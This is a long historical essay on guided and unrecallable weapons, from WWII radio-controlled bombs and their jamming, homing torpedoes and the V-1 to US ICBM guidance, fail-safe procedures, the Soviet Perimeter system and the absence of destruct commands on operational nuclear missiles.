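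The steering signal alternated between tones of 1,000 and 1,500 hertz about ten times a second. If one tone lasted 80 milliseconds and the other 20, the bomb turned to one side, and reversing the durations turned it to the other. Another pair of tones moved it up or down. The operator could steer the bomb throughout its flight, which usually lasted less than a minute, but only while he could see both the bomb and the ship. With the Fritz X, the bomber also had to fly straight and level until impact, which made it an easy target for fighters.

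On 9 September 1943 two Fritz X bombs sank the Italian battleship Roma as it sailed to surrender to the Allies, killing 1,393 people. On 26 November an Hs 293 sank the troopship Rohna off Algeria. According to the National WWII Museum, it was the only hit in a wave of 42 bombs and killed 1,015 American soldiers.

### How well did jamming work?

In their first attempt at jamming, Allied ships off Salerno targeted a band around 20 megahertz, a guess based on prisoners' reports. C.I.C. (1945), a US Navy magazine, observed that this seemed to improve morale without affecting the missiles. The Navy then sent two destroyer escorts, the Frederick C. Davis and the Herbert C. Jones, to the Mediterranean with receivers that covered nearly the whole radio spectrum. On 6 November they picked up the signals between 48 and 50 megahertz. Their crews rebuilt their jammers for that band and, on the day the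 Rohna sank, reported several bombs going out of control.

A jammer had to match the bomb's frequency almost exactly, and there were about 20 possible frequencies. The bomb's antenna also received signals from the bomber above better than signals from ships. The Navy trained its operators to find a signal and jam it within 15 seconds.

*General Instructions for Guided Missile Countermeasure Systems* (Lutz, 1944) explained two jamming methods to the crews. A jammer could block the bomb's receiver with a strong signal or noise, but the German operator might regain control if the jamming stopped. It could also imitate the steering tones to turn the bomb away, which worked better but required exact knowledge of the code. The British avoided having to search for the right frequency by jamming at 3 megahertz, the internal frequency to which the bomb's receiver converted every channel. A powerful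 signal at that frequency could block the receiver on any channel.

Lutz, an engineer at the Naval Research Laboratory, doubted the early reports that jamming had worked. So many Hs 293s were defective, he wrote, that a crew could easily see one fall out of control and assume they had jammed it. Nobody had yet matched the start of jamming to changes in a missile's path.

The record at Anzio, where the Allies landed in January 1944, supports his caution. C.I.C. claimed that jamming there sharply reduced the percentage of hits and that no US warship was hit. But *The Luftwaffe Anti-Shipping Missile Threat During WW II* (Bogart, 1980) records that an Hs 293 exploded beside the Herbert C. Jones, one of the jamming ships, and damaged her. Another sank the British cruiser Spartan, killing 64 of her crew. A bomb that responded to its operator was about as likely to do damage at Anzio as at Salerno,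 where the Allies did not yet have working jammers. NAVELEX, the US Navy's electronics command, later credited jamming with preventing any further hits on capital ships. The lack of hits is weaker evidence for jamming than it seems, because by Anzio the Germans had switched from the Fritz X, their weapon against such ships, to the more manoeuvrable Hs 293.

Jamming probably worked better from the spring of 1944, after the Allies had examined captured bombs and built more powerful equipment. C.I.C. reported that no radio-controlled bomb hit a ship in any convoy with jamming escorts. In the first four days of the landings in southern France, only one of about 20 bombs hit. The historian Martin Bollinger, whose figures Isegoria's *The Nazi Smart Bombs* (2014) reproduces, also thinks jamming gave some protection by the Normandy landings in June.

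| Stage | Guided bombs |
|---|---|
| Left the airfield on a bomber | About 1,200 |
| Launched | About 700 |
| Responded to guidance | About 470 |
| Hit a ship or damaged one with a near miss | At most 51 |

About 500 bombs never left their aircraft, so jamming did not cause their failure. Jamming could explain some of the roughly 420 misses by bombs that had responded to guidance, and perhaps some of the 230 apparent malfunctions. But the operators also had to see through smoke and cloud, and Bollinger suggests that radio signals bouncing off the sea may have interfered with the controls.

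He considers Allied fighters by far the most important factor. They shot down many of the bombers and drove the rest to attack at dusk or at night, when their aim was worse. About 15% of sorties ended in the loss of the aircraft, so a pilot had a one-in-five chance of returning safely from ten missions. Command guidance kept the bomb under control but required the bomber to stay near the target, and by 1944 the Luftwaffe could no longer sustain the losses. It disbanded the two bomber units in August, partly to save fuel for fighters.

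### The German answer to jamming

The Hs 293B used a spool of wire instead of a radio link to counter jamming, according to the Australian War Memorial's *Henschel Hs 293 Guided Missile*. The wire equipment could replace the radio set fairly easily and worked at up to about 12 kilometres, more than the usual launch distance. Wire guidance would have kept the operator in full control, yet the Luftwaffe never used it in combat.

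Historians disagree about how hard the Germans tried to protect the radio link. Cox writes that they quickly took steps to defeat the jammers. Lutz suspected in 1944 that they were switching on extra transmitters as decoys, because his colleagues heard many more signals than they saw missiles. Bollinger concludes that the Germans never really addressed the possibility of jamming, although they did protect their air-defence radars against it. C.I.C. supports him on one point, reporting that the Allies found no evidence that the Germans ever moved outside the original band.

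If Bollinger is right, the explanation may be the one that troubled Lutz. About a third of the bombs malfunctioned after launch, so a German operator who lost control of one had little reason to suspect enemy jamming. Jamming can push a force to change its weapons only if the force notices it. The threshold in the earlier example therefore applies to the share of attacks that officers believe they are losing to jamming.

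Radio control could fail without enemy interference. In the American Operation Aphrodite, crews took off in worn-out bombers full of explosives, handed control to another aircraft and parachuted out. Schneider and MacDonald, in *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, count 14 missions by the Army and Navy, in which four crew members died and no aircraft hit its target. The Japanese suicide plane, which C.I.C. called a "personnel-controlled bomb", had a pilot aboard to steer it, so its control could not be jammed.

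### The V-1: a preset course to a city

The V-1, which Germany launched at London from June 1944, was a small pilotless jet aircraft carrying about a ton of explosive. An autopilot held its heading with gyroscopes and a compass. A small propeller on the nose turned in flight, and after a preset number of turns a counter put the aircraft into a dive. Launch crews set the direction and distance beforehand and could not change them afterwards. As C.I.C. pointed out, the V-1 could not be jammed because it received no steering signals.

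Germany launched roughly 10,000 V-1s at England, and about 2,400 reached the London area. V-1s killed more than 6,000 people in Britain. Their accuracy is usually estimated as a circle about 19 miles across for early V-1s and about 7 miles across by the end of the war. A 19-mile circle covers some 280 square miles, so if the impacts were spread evenly, one in 280 would land in any particular square mile. In a 7-mile circle, one in 38 would.

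The V-1 was therefore predictable only against a very large target. Its crews could foresee that many would fall on London, but they had almost no chance of hitting a chosen factory or dock. Monash University's *Henschel Hs 293* describes the guidance of the V-1 and the V-2 rocket as so rudimentary that success meant hitting a target as vast as London. Japan accepted even less predictability. Schneider and MacDonald report that Japan released 9,300 balloons carrying explosives, of which 361 reached North America.

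The V-1 could not be jammed, but the Allies had other defences against it. It flew straight at a steady height, which made it easier for gunners and fighter pilots to shoot down. The Allies also attacked the factories and launch sites. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, an official American history, dates the start of these operations to the spring of 1943, a year before the first launch. The Germans relied partly on agents to report where V-1s fell, but British intelligence controlled those agents and had them send misleading reports so that the launch crews would shorten the range. How many lives this saved is uncertain. For the V-2, Price (1985), in *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*, records only that planned electronic countermeasures came to nothing.

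### Weapons that found their own way to the target

Homing weapons carried a sensor that corrected their path, so they needed neither a link to an operator nor an exact course. Nobody could stop them after release. Paul Scharre, quoted in *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms* (Lipton, 2023), compares such munitions to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect".

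The American Mark 24 torpedo, known as Fido, entered combat in May 1943. Aircraft dropped it near a submarine that had just dived. Underwater microphones around its body picked up the noise of the submarine's propellers, and the torpedo steered towards the louder side. If the microphones detected nothing, it circled and searched. In Work's classification, it is a fire-and-forget weapon, since the aircrew chose the target.

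But Fido could not distinguish a German propeller from an American one. Its users dealt with this mostly by controlling where and when they dropped it. They waited until the submarine was under water, partly because a U-boat on the surface could outrun the torpedo, and they kept it away from friendly submarines. The torpedo's depth control was also meant to keep it from homing on surface ships. Within those limits Fido behaved fairly predictably, for much the same reason as the CAPTOR mine did.

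The main German acoustic torpedo, the T5, entered combat in September 1943 and was meant for use against the escorts that hunted U-boats. It compared the noise at two receivers in its nose and turned towards the stronger. It worked best against ships moving at about 10 to 18 knots, because slower ships made too little noise and faster ones could outrun it. A captain could aim at one escort and hit another ship that was louder or closer. The T5 also could not distinguish a ship from a noisemaker, and within weeks the Allies were towing noisy metal devices behind their escorts. These drew the torpedo away much as a false signal draws away a radio-controlled bomb, except that they deceived its sensor rather than a radio link.

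The Bat, an American glide bomb of 1945, sent out radar pulses and followed the echoes to a ship. Radio News' *Guided Missiles* (1948) reports that patrol bombers released it from outside the range of anti-aircraft guns. The crew selected a target on radar before release. A ship in open water gave a clear echo, but near land the Bat could follow an echo from the shore instead. Radar of that period also could not show a ship's nationality or whether it carried troops or patients. The magazine claims that Bats sank "many tons of enemy shipping", but this is probably somewhat exaggerated for publicity, since the weapon arrived only in the last months of the war.

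### Torpedoes that came back

On the night of 24 October 1944 the American submarine Tang fired its last torpedo at a Japanese ship in the Taiwan Strait. The torpedo broke the surface, curved left and came back. The captain, Richard O'Kane, called for emergency speed and tried to swing clear, but it hit the submarine's stern. Of the 87 men aboard, nine survived. The US Navy's account rests on the testimony of the survivors, several of whom had watched from the bridge as the torpedo turned.

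The Tang's torpedo was a Mark 18, an electric weapon with no homing device. A gyroscope was supposed to keep it on a straight course, so its return was a steering fault, not an error in target selection. The same kind of failure probably sank the submarine Tullibee in March 1944, though that conclusion rests on one survivor's account. In 1942 the British cruiser Trinidad also hit herself with a torpedo in Arctic waters.

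An acoustic torpedo could home on the submarine that fired it even when it was working correctly, because the submarine also made noise. German designers gave the T5 a minimum run of about 400 metres before it armed. The navy ordered crews to dive to 60 metres immediately after firing from a bow tube, and to keep completely silent after firing from a stern tube. The American Mark 27, which was developed from Fido for submarines to fire at escorts, had a depth limit to keep it above the submarine that launched it.

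The T5 has been suspected of sinking two U-boats, U-972 and U-377, which disappeared without survivors in the winter of 1943–44. Later research attributes the loss of U-377 to depth charges from British warships, and nobody knows what happened to U-972. The orders to dive are better evidence than either loss, because they show that the German navy took the danger seriously and kept the weapon anyway.

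These precautions also kept crews from seeing whether they had hit anything. A crew that had dived deep could only hear explosions, and torpedoes sometimes exploded in a ship's wake or at the end of their run. After the T5's first convoy battle, U-boat crews claimed to have sunk about a dozen escorts, but the Allies had lost three. The German navy therefore judged the torpedo on inflated results, which made its risks look more worthwhile than they were.

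No navy appears to have withdrawn a torpedo because it circled. The Germans soon replaced an earlier acoustic model, the T4, but they did so because the T5 was faster. The US Navy used the Mark 18 until the end of the war. This is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because the survivors of the Tang and the Tullibee were in Japanese prison camps and could not report what had happened until after Japan's surrender. The Navy did know of other circular runs, from crews that had dodged their own torpedoes.

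The Navy's torpedo designs suggest that it gave the danger of circular runs low priority. The Mark 15 torpedo, which destroyers fired, reportedly had a collar to prevent them, but the Mark 14, the submarines' standard torpedo, never received one. The Navy kept the Mark 14 for decades after the war, even though it knew how the Tang had sunk. Later American torpedoes did carry devices that shut them down if they turned back towards the submarine. The case for refusing a weapon should be strongest when it endangers the navy's own crews, yet this danger led only to new procedures and, eventually, better designs.

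### Jamming as a motive, and the effect of war

The evidence suggests that these forces adopted weapons nobody could steer because of range, the limits of radio under water and the loss of aircrew. Jamming explains little, since work on Fido began in December 1941 and on the V-1 in 1942, before the Allies had jammed any guided bombs. Fido had no radio link because radio barely penetrates water. The V-1 was cheap, needed no crew and flew much farther than an operator could see. When the Allies did jam radio links, the Germans designed a wire to keep control but did not use it.

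The V-1 had no radio link to jam, which was an incidental but important advantage. Once V-1s were flying, the Allies could not stop them with a jamming transmitter and had to bomb the launch sites and shoot down the missiles. A staff that compared the V-1 campaign with the use of radio-guided bombs after the war could reasonably have concluded that a weapon without a radio link was harder to stop.

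The weapons a force accepted in 1944 also depended on its alternatives. The Luftwaffe could no longer send piloted bombers over England in large numbers without ruinous losses, so even a very inaccurate flying bomb was attractive. The German government was also willing to kill civilians in a city, which made the V-1's inaccuracy tolerable. The same weapon would have been nearly useless to an air force that wanted to destroy one factory without hitting the streets around it. The V-1 is therefore poor evidence of how much unpredictability officers accept when they care about bystanders.

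War also hurried development. The Mark 18, for example, was a rushed American copy of a captured German torpedo. But haste does not explain all the faults of wartime weapons, because torpedoes developed in peacetime were unreliable too. Schneider and MacDonald quote the historian Robert Gannon, who called the Navy's torpedoes at the start of the war "barely less erratic than their World War I forefathers", after two decades in which the Navy had given them low priority.

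Evidence from peacetime is thin and points both ways. The recorded reasons for cancelling the gyroscopic flying bomb in 1921 are money and poor results, so the cancellation is weak evidence of restraint. After 1945 the United States kept acoustic torpedoes in service and developed new ones. It also built its own version of the V-1, the Loon, which the Navy fired from submarines starting in 1947. With no enemy jamming its signals and no city to bombard, the Navy added radio guidance so that operators could steer the missile after launch.

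## How air forces came to accept ballistic missiles that could not be recalled

The US Army Air Forces, which became the independent US Air Force in 1947, also expected to steer their long-range missiles. They relied on this expectation in April 1946, in a dispute with the rest of the Army over who should develop such weapons. According to Neufeld (1990), an official history of the Air Force's ballistic missiles, they offered to develop every missile that operators could control in flight and leave the others to the Army's supply branch. The War Department rejected the offer. In 1959 the Air Force put into service a missile that nobody could steer for the last 25 minutes of a 30-minute flight.

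### Why a ballistic missile cannot turn back

A ballistic missile burns its engines only for the first few minutes. It steers by swivelling the engines or deflecting their exhaust, so it cannot change course once they stop. Fins would not help because there is almost no air at that height. The warhead separates and follows a path fixed by its speed and direction at that moment. A radio signal could at most set off an explosive charge, and American nuclear missiles in service carry no such device.

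General Thomas Power headed the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the Air Force's nuclear bombers and later its missiles. Figures published with his 1957 article in Air University Quarterly Review showed that the Atlas, the first American intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), would cover its full range of 5,500 nautical miles in just over 30 minutes.

| Time after launch | What happens | What can still change the path |
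|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 minutes | The engines lift the missile out of the atmosphere and build up its speed | The guidance system, by turning the engines |
| About 5 minutes | The engines stop and the warhead separates | Nothing from here on |
| 5 to 29 minutes | The warhead coasts to a height of several hundred miles and falls back | Nothing |
| Last minute or so | The warhead re-enters the atmosphere at about 25 times the speed of sound | Only air resistance and wind, slightly |

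Later missiles stopped steering sooner. *The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975), a RAND Corporation study for the Air Force, lists burn times totalling 170 seconds for the three stages of the Minuteman II. The Minuteman III, which carried several warheads, had an extra manoeuvring stage that could burn for another 440 seconds to aim each warhead. All steering was still over about ten minutes after launch.

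The guidance system therefore has to get the speed right before the engines stop. Over short distances, range grows with the square of speed, so an error of 1% in speed causes an error of about 2% in range. Intercontinental range is more sensitive to speed. On the lowest-energy path over 5,500 nautical miles, the missile needs a speed of about 7.2 kilometres per second, and an error of one metre per second moves the point of impact by about six kilometres.

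In 1951 the Air Force asked the aircraft company Convair to study a missile accurate enough that half of those fired would land within 1,500 feet of the target. If speed were the only source of error, the missile's speed would have had to be accurate to within about seven centimetres per second, or one part in 100,000.

### From radio commands to on-board instruments

German engineers had faced a simpler version of this problem with the V-2, the rocket that Germany fired at London and other cities from September 1944. Gyroscopes kept it on course while its engine burned for about a minute. The Germans developed two ways to shut off the engine. A radio station on the ground could measure the rocket's speed and transmit the command, or an instrument on board could add up the rocket's acceleration and shut off the engine itself. In combat, crews mostly used the on-board method. With it, mobile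 launch crews needed no ground station and the Allies had no signal to jam, which may be one reason why Allied plans for electronic countermeasures came to nothing.

The first Atlas in service, the Atlas D, went back to radio guidance. A radar on the ground tracked the missile, a computer worked out where it would land, and a transmitter sent it steering corrections and the command to stop its engines. In principle an operator could have used this link to send the missile off course, but engineers had installed it for accuracy, because a ground computer could be as large as necessary and the instruments that then fitted inside a missile were less precise. Neufeld reports that in test flights in 1959 the Atlas D was considerably more accurate than the expected circular error probable of one nautical mile.

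The Air Force nevertheless removed the link from the next two models, the Atlas E and F. These used inertial guidance, in which on-board instruments measure the missile's motion, so they needed no outside input after launch.

The Air Force probably chose inertial guidance mainly to help the missiles survive an attack. Neufeld records that it would make it easier to spread a squadron's nine missiles over nine separate sites, apparently in a plan for the Titan, a second ICBM. Under the Air Force's plans of December 1959, Atlas E launchers would stand 18 miles apart and withstand a blast pressure of 25 pounds per square inch, while Atlas F launchers would stand 7 to 10 miles apart and withstand 100 pounds per square inch. A shared radio station would have undone much of this protection, because destroying it would have disabled every missile that depended on it.

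The link also limited how fast a squadron could fire, because a station could guide only one missile at a time and each took about five minutes. If a station served three missiles, the third could launch no sooner than ten minutes after the first, and with nine missiles the last would wait 40 minutes, long enough for a Soviet missile launched at the same time as the first to land.

It is harder to show that jamming was a motive. During the five minutes that mattered, the missile was over or near the United States, thousands of miles from transmitters on Soviet soil, though a ship or an agent could have come closer. An enemy would probably have found it easier to bomb the ground station than to jam its signal. A force may therefore give up a link that nobody is jamming if the equipment at its own end is easy to destroy.

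The missiles did not become less predictable as a result. According to Builder and his co-authors, the inertially guided Minuteman II had a circular error probable of 2,800 feet at first and 2,200 feet by 1975, far better than the Air Force had expected of the radio-guided Atlas D.

### What the Air Force had against missiles

The Air Force spent little on long-range ballistic missiles before 1954. During the budget cuts of 1947 it cancelled the MX-774, a Convair rocket, but kept several winged missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*. From fiscal year 1951 to 1954 the Atlas ballistic missile received $26.2 million, while two winged missiles, the Snark and the Navaho, received $450 million. An account from the Federation of American Scientists says studies had found that winged missiles would be less accurate, less dependable and more expensive,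 and therefore attributes the Air Force's preference for them mainly to "emotional and cultural resistance".

The political scientist Edmund Beard made the best-known case for this explanation in 1976, when he argued that the United States could have had an ICBM considerably earlier if the Air Force had been less devoted to bombers. Beard and the Air Force historian Robert Perry drew on a famous study of US Navy officers who, between 1900 and 1902, resisted a much better method of aiming guns because it threatened their way of life.

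Gainor (2011), in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, disputes the comparison between the ICBM and the Navy's new gunnery. The gunnery was ready for use, whereas in 1954 the first American ICBM was still five years from deployment. Gainor thinks the limited power of early atomic bombs and the difficulty of building long-range missiles mattered more than reluctance to give up crewed aircraft.

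The spending figures are hard for either side to explain. Neither the Snark nor the Navaho had a pilot, so the wish to keep pilots cannot explain why the Air Force preferred them to the Atlas. Accuracy cannot explain it either, if the studies favoured the Atlas. Weight may explain part of the preference. A jet engine takes its oxygen from the air, but a rocket must carry its own, so a jet-powered winged missile could more easily lift an early atomic bomb, which weighed about five tons.

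The figures are also evidence that recall was not the main objection. The Air Force was willing to pay for the Snark, even though the missile navigated by star sightings from its on-board instruments and its launch crew could not have steered it like a bomber.

Resistance is easier to document after 1954, when the technical case against the ICBM was weaker. General Curtis LeMay, who led SAC from 1948 to 1957, expected the Atlas to be unreliable and wanted its money for bombers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White vs. LeMay* (2013) recounts his meeting with Bernard Schriever, the general in charge of developing the missile. LeMay asked how large a warhead it could carry. When told one megaton, he compared it to a firecracker and told Schriever to come back when he had something bigger. In a 1955 memorandum, LeMay proposed cancelling as many missile programmes as necessary to pay for more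 bombers.

LeMay also said, in a remark quoted by Neufeld, that an ICBM would be the "ultimate weapon" if it had "instantaneous launch" and acceptable reliability, accuracy and explosive power. He did not list the ability to recall it as a condition.

Power raised the problem of recall only in the winter of 1957–58, more than three years after the Air Force had committed itself to the Atlas. He said it might be even more serious than the missile's vulnerability to future defences. After launch, nobody could divert a missile to another target, correct for poor knowledge of the target's location, or directly check whether the missile had followed its instructions. The only way to cancel a launch was to destroy the missile before it landed, which he called "a very high, if not fatal, price to pay for an error". He still recommended matching missiles to suitable missions and did not suggest doing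 without them.

The inability to recall missiles therefore seems to have been a minor reason for air forces' resistance, well behind performance, money and attachment to bombers. These motives are hard to separate completely, because one reason to be attached to a bomber is that its crew can think. LeMay told Congress in 1956 that bombers would get through any defence, and later said that a force with manned weapons would have the advantage over one without them. Some of what historians call cultural resistance may have been a preference for keeping people in control during an attack.

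### The decision of 1954

In March 1954 the Air Force decided to give the ICBM a high priority, and on 14 May its vice chief of staff, General Thomas White, put the Atlas missile at the top of its development list. The most important change behind these decisions was the prospect of light thermonuclear warheads, which use nuclear fusion to release far more energy than earlier bombs. These warheads made both weight and accuracy much less of a problem.

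The distance at which a blast has a given strength grows with the cube root of the explosive power. A one-megaton warhead is about 50 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, so it does the same damage about 3.7 times as far away. By this rough calculation, missing by 5,500 feet with the larger warhead is about as good as missing by 1,500 feet with the smaller one. The Air Force later expected the Atlas D to miss by close to 5,500 feet, or nine-tenths of a nautical mile. It could accept a less accurate missile because the larger warhead would devastate an area about 14 times as large, which put people living near the target in greater danger.

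Fear of the Soviet Union added urgency. Neufeld writes that the news in August 1953 of a Soviet hydrogen device, and intelligence reports of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles, helped convince Trevor Gardner, a civilian official in the Air Force, that the danger outweighed the need to save money. Perry claimed that by 1953 American intelligence had reliable information about an advanced Soviet programme. Gainor found no evidence for this and dates the start of both countries' ICBM programmes to about the spring of 1954. He also notes that the Soviet Union was probably developing missiles to shoot down bombers, which gave the Air Force a practical reason to want an alternative to them.

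Much of the pressure to develop the ICBM came from civilians. Bair concludes in *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States* that the original impetus came from outside military channels, and connects this with the threat that the ICBM posed to the bombers' mission and budget. White then set up a separate organisation under Schriever, with its own funding, so that officers who preferred bombers could not withhold money from the project. LeMay declared that the missiles would never be operational. When White became chief of staff in 1957, he made LeMay his deputy, which put his leading critic under his direct authority. White later recalled telling his staff that the build-up of missiles was bad for the traditional Air Force but vital for the country.

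The vulnerability of bomber bases strengthened the case for missiles. An enemy missile would leave only a few minutes' warning, too little for most bombers to take off, and engineers could protect a missile site against blast much more easily than a runway full of aircraft. Power made this argument in the same article in which he worried that missiles could not be recalled. He also listed speed, range and quick reaction as the missile's chief attractions, so he was knowingly weighing those benefits against the loss of control after launch.

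The Soviet threat was smaller than Americans feared. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on one of its new ICBMs in October 1957, but by 1960 it had only two ICBMs, according to *Echoes That Never Were* (Pomeroy, 2006). That year the US Strategic Air Command had 12 Atlas missiles and 1,735 bombers. By the end of 1964 the United States had deployed 931 ICBMs.

### Bombers that turned back unless ordered on

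SAC already had a way to respond to a warning that might be false. Under a procedure called "fail-safe", and later "positive control", bomber crews could take off on warning and fly towards their targets. They turned back at a set point outside enemy territory unless they had received a second, coded order to attack. A false alarm would therefore only waste fuel and risk some accidents, provided that nobody sent the second order by mistake.

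The procedure was safe because crews went home if they heard nothing, even when the radio had failed or an enemy had jammed it. Under an ordinary recall system, bombers attack unless someone calls them back, so the same radio failure would have been catastrophic. In keeping with the always/never dilemma, SAC accepted a greater chance that a genuine order would not get through in exchange for this safety. The procedure also depended on bombers being slow, because they took hours to reach the Soviet Union and so gave leaders time to check a warning.

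Missiles could not be recalled, so Power proposed delaying the decision to launch them. He wrote that without reliable technical safeguards, SAC would probably hold its missiles until it had "definite proof of aggression", perhaps even the explosion of enemy bombs. The missiles would then have to survive an attack, so he concluded that their launch sites should be spread widely and built to resist blast.

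That safeguard weakened when Soviet missiles began to threaten the silos. *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024) describes how the Pentagon adopted a "launch under attack" posture, in which the president could fire the ICBMs before incoming warheads destroyed them. The United States has kept this option for about half a century, and it depends on warnings from satellites and radars. According to the command-and-control expert Bruce Blair, early-warning crews in the two most frightening false alarms took eight minutes to cancel the alarm instead of the three they were allowed, and lost their jobs for it.

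The US government's 2022 review of nuclear policy stated that the country keeps the ability to launch under attack but does not rely on it. General George Lee Butler, who led the nuclear forces from 1992 to 1994, said that war planning had nevertheless come to push presidents strongly towards launching before the first enemy warhead arrived. A weapon that cannot be recalled is much easier to manage if its owner can wait before launching it, and the fear of losing the silos to an attack took away some of the time that Power's solution relied on.

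### Control before launch

Since nobody could correct a mistake after launch, the Air Force concentrated its safeguards on the people who would carry out the order. The two officers in a Minuteman crew both check a coded launch order against codes kept in a locked safe. They must then turn keys at the same time, at positions too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew elsewhere in the squadron normally has to do the same for the missiles to launch immediately. These rules protect against a rogue or confused officer, but not against a genuine order that a president gives because of a false warning.

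Leaders had little choice in how to fire the first Minutemen, which entered service in 1962. In a RAND study, Builder and colleagues list one target for each missile, or two in the 1963 version, and describe the original firing doctrine as a "single spasm" response. They list selective launch among the improvements for the Minuteman II of the mid-1960s, along with a memory for eight targets and a choice of war plans. Some later accounts say that, in the original design, one launch order would have fired all 50 missiles in a squadron. The RAND study supports the narrower claim that selective launch was added later.

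By the mid-1970s the Air Force was also installing equipment that would cut the time needed to retarget one missile from 24 hours to 36 minutes, and the whole force from 45 days to ten hours. Leaders thus gained control over which missiles to fire and at which targets, but they still could not control a missile in flight.

Other parts of the system existed to ensure that a launch order would get through. Each squadron had five underground launch centres, any of which could launch any of the squadron's 50 missiles, and SAC could also send launch commands from aircraft. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* explains that the crew must answer a prompt every six hours. If nobody responds within ten minutes, for instance because the crew is dead, the missiles begin to accept launch commands from an aircraft, but they do not launch by themselves. From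 1963 to 1991 the Air Force also had rockets that could broadcast a launch order from space.

### Perimeter and its disputed crew

The Soviet Union built a comparable system, Perimeter, in case a surprise attack killed its leaders. They could activate it during a crisis, before any attack. If it was then triggered, small command rockets would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Few details are public, and the main disagreement is over what would have happened between activation and the launch of the command rockets.

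In 1993, The New York Times described an automatic system that would signal the rockets if sensors near the ground detected a nuclear attack on Moscow and communications with top commanders had broken down. The journalist David Hoffman, in a book and interviews from 2009, instead described three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker. The leader could delegate the decision to them, and if the Kremlin was destroyed, they would have to choose whether to launch.

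Hoffman's version is somewhat more credible than the newspaper's because it is later and more specific about the crew, but both are journalists' accounts of a secret system. They agree that somebody had to switch the system on. The three officers are less of a safeguard than a crew that is free to ask questions. They might have regarded their choice as a formality, since they would have been cut off from their superiors, with advance permission to launch and evidence that nuclear weapons had hit Moscow. But they could still have doubted the evidence, as Petrov did in 1983.

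Perimeter fits the prediction by Horowitz and colleagues that states automate more when they doubt their forces would survive. But the United States, whose arsenal was more secure, also built rockets to transmit launch orders. The War Zone points out that the American system required an active decision to use it. If Perimeter was automatic, Soviet leaders could decide before an attack, and nobody had to decide again once it began.

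### Uncontrolled or only irrevocable?

The four kinds of control changed differently as air forces moved from bombers to missiles.

| Weapon | Authorisation | Target selection | Predictability | Post-launch control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber under fail-safe | Needed twice, to take off and to attack | By people; the crew can adapt | Depends on the crew and enemy defences | Until the bombs fall |
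| Atlas D | Once | By people, before launch | Fairly high | Radio steering for about five minutes |
| Atlas E and F, Minuteman | Once | By people, before launch | Fairly high, then higher as guidance improved | None |
| Missiles launched through Perimeter | Partly in advance; the crew's role is disputed | By people, before launch | High for the flight; uncertain for the decision to launch | None |

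The Air Force thus accepted a weapon it could not recall, but people always chose the target, and the Air Force spent heavily on making the point of impact more predictable. Perimeter comes closer to an uncontrolled weapon because its designers may have automated the authorisation to launch, but its missiles would still have flown to targets that people had chosen.

Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept its bombers alongside its ballistic missiles, so leaders still had a force they could recall. Its acceptance of weapons that could not be recalled was therefore less than complete. Air forces have not had to show whether they would rely entirely on such weapons.

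The way the Air Force made up for the loss of recall also limits how far the missile's history applies to autonomous weapons. Cities and silos do not move, so planners can learn nearly everything they need to know about them before launch, and a careful decision at that point can replace some of the control they lack afterwards. When a weapon searches for a moving target, the facts that matter become available only after its release. Longer waits and additional launch keys do not solve this problem, because operators cannot examine in advance a vehicle that has not yet driven into the search area.

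## Why operational nuclear missiles have no destruct command

Just after midnight on 1 November 2023, a US Space Force unit, Space Launch Delta 30, blew up an unarmed Minuteman III over the Pacific after something went wrong on its test flight from California. The unit's official statement, *Minuteman III Test Provides Vital Data Before Termination*, says the unit "safely terminated" the missile. The War Zone's *Minuteman III Ballistic Missile Ordered To Destroy Itself During Test Launch* explains that "termination" is a euphemism for making a missile destroy itself. Another Minuteman III test flight ended in the same way in 2018.

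Test missiles usually carry explosives on the airframe, which a range safety officer can set off by radio if the missile strays. The roughly 400 Minuteman IIIs in their silos have no such destruct command, although the Air Force knows how to build one that works at least for the minutes when the engines are burning. An enemy who could trigger the command would gain far more by destroying a real missile in a war than by destroying a test missile.

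### General Power's objection

The usual explanation goes back to General Thomas Power of SAC, who had himself complained that nobody could recall a missile. Power warned that any means of calling back or blowing up a missile "would create a fail-disable potential for knowledge agents", who could use it to turn the missile into a dud (Eric Schlosser, *Command and Control*, quoted in Allen and Levin, *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, 2024). "Knowledge agents" is probably a slip for "knowledgeable agents", meaning spies or saboteurs who had learned how the mechanism worked. Schlosser adds that SAC feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate all its missiles in flight.

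The remark is hard to trace further back. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) presents some of the documents behind Schlosser's book but does not identify any of them as the source. Power headed SAC from July 1957 to November 1964, according to Air Force Magazine (2011), so he probably said it in those years.

His remark could apply to a launch lock as well as a destruct command, since an enemy who controlled either could make a missile useless. Officials were considering locks for the Minuteman in the early 1960s. The remark is therefore good evidence that SAC feared sabotage through its own safeguards, but weaker evidence that it had studied destruct commands.

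### The dispute over locks

The armed services raised much the same objection to permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops among the people the locks should stop, but gives the original motive as control over allies that had American weapons on their territory. At a closed congressional hearing in 1961, Representative Chet Holifield said the Italians only had to hit the American officer with a blackjack to get his key to the American missiles in Italy.

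An early version of the lock used a four-digit code, split between two custodians, and took up to two and a half minutes to open. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. They cared more about readiness and considered the weapons in Europe safe enough already, but the Kennedy administration developed the locks anyway.

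Some of the resistance may have had little to do with engineering. *When your security is too secure*, a 2025 post to a cryptography mailing list, attributes much of it to senior generals who thought Kennedy too young and too liberal and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. A mailing-list post is weak evidence of what generals thought sixty years earlier, but such distrust was at least plausible. General Horace Wade, who had served under Power, later said he used to worry that Power controlled so many weapons and could have launched them under certain conditions.

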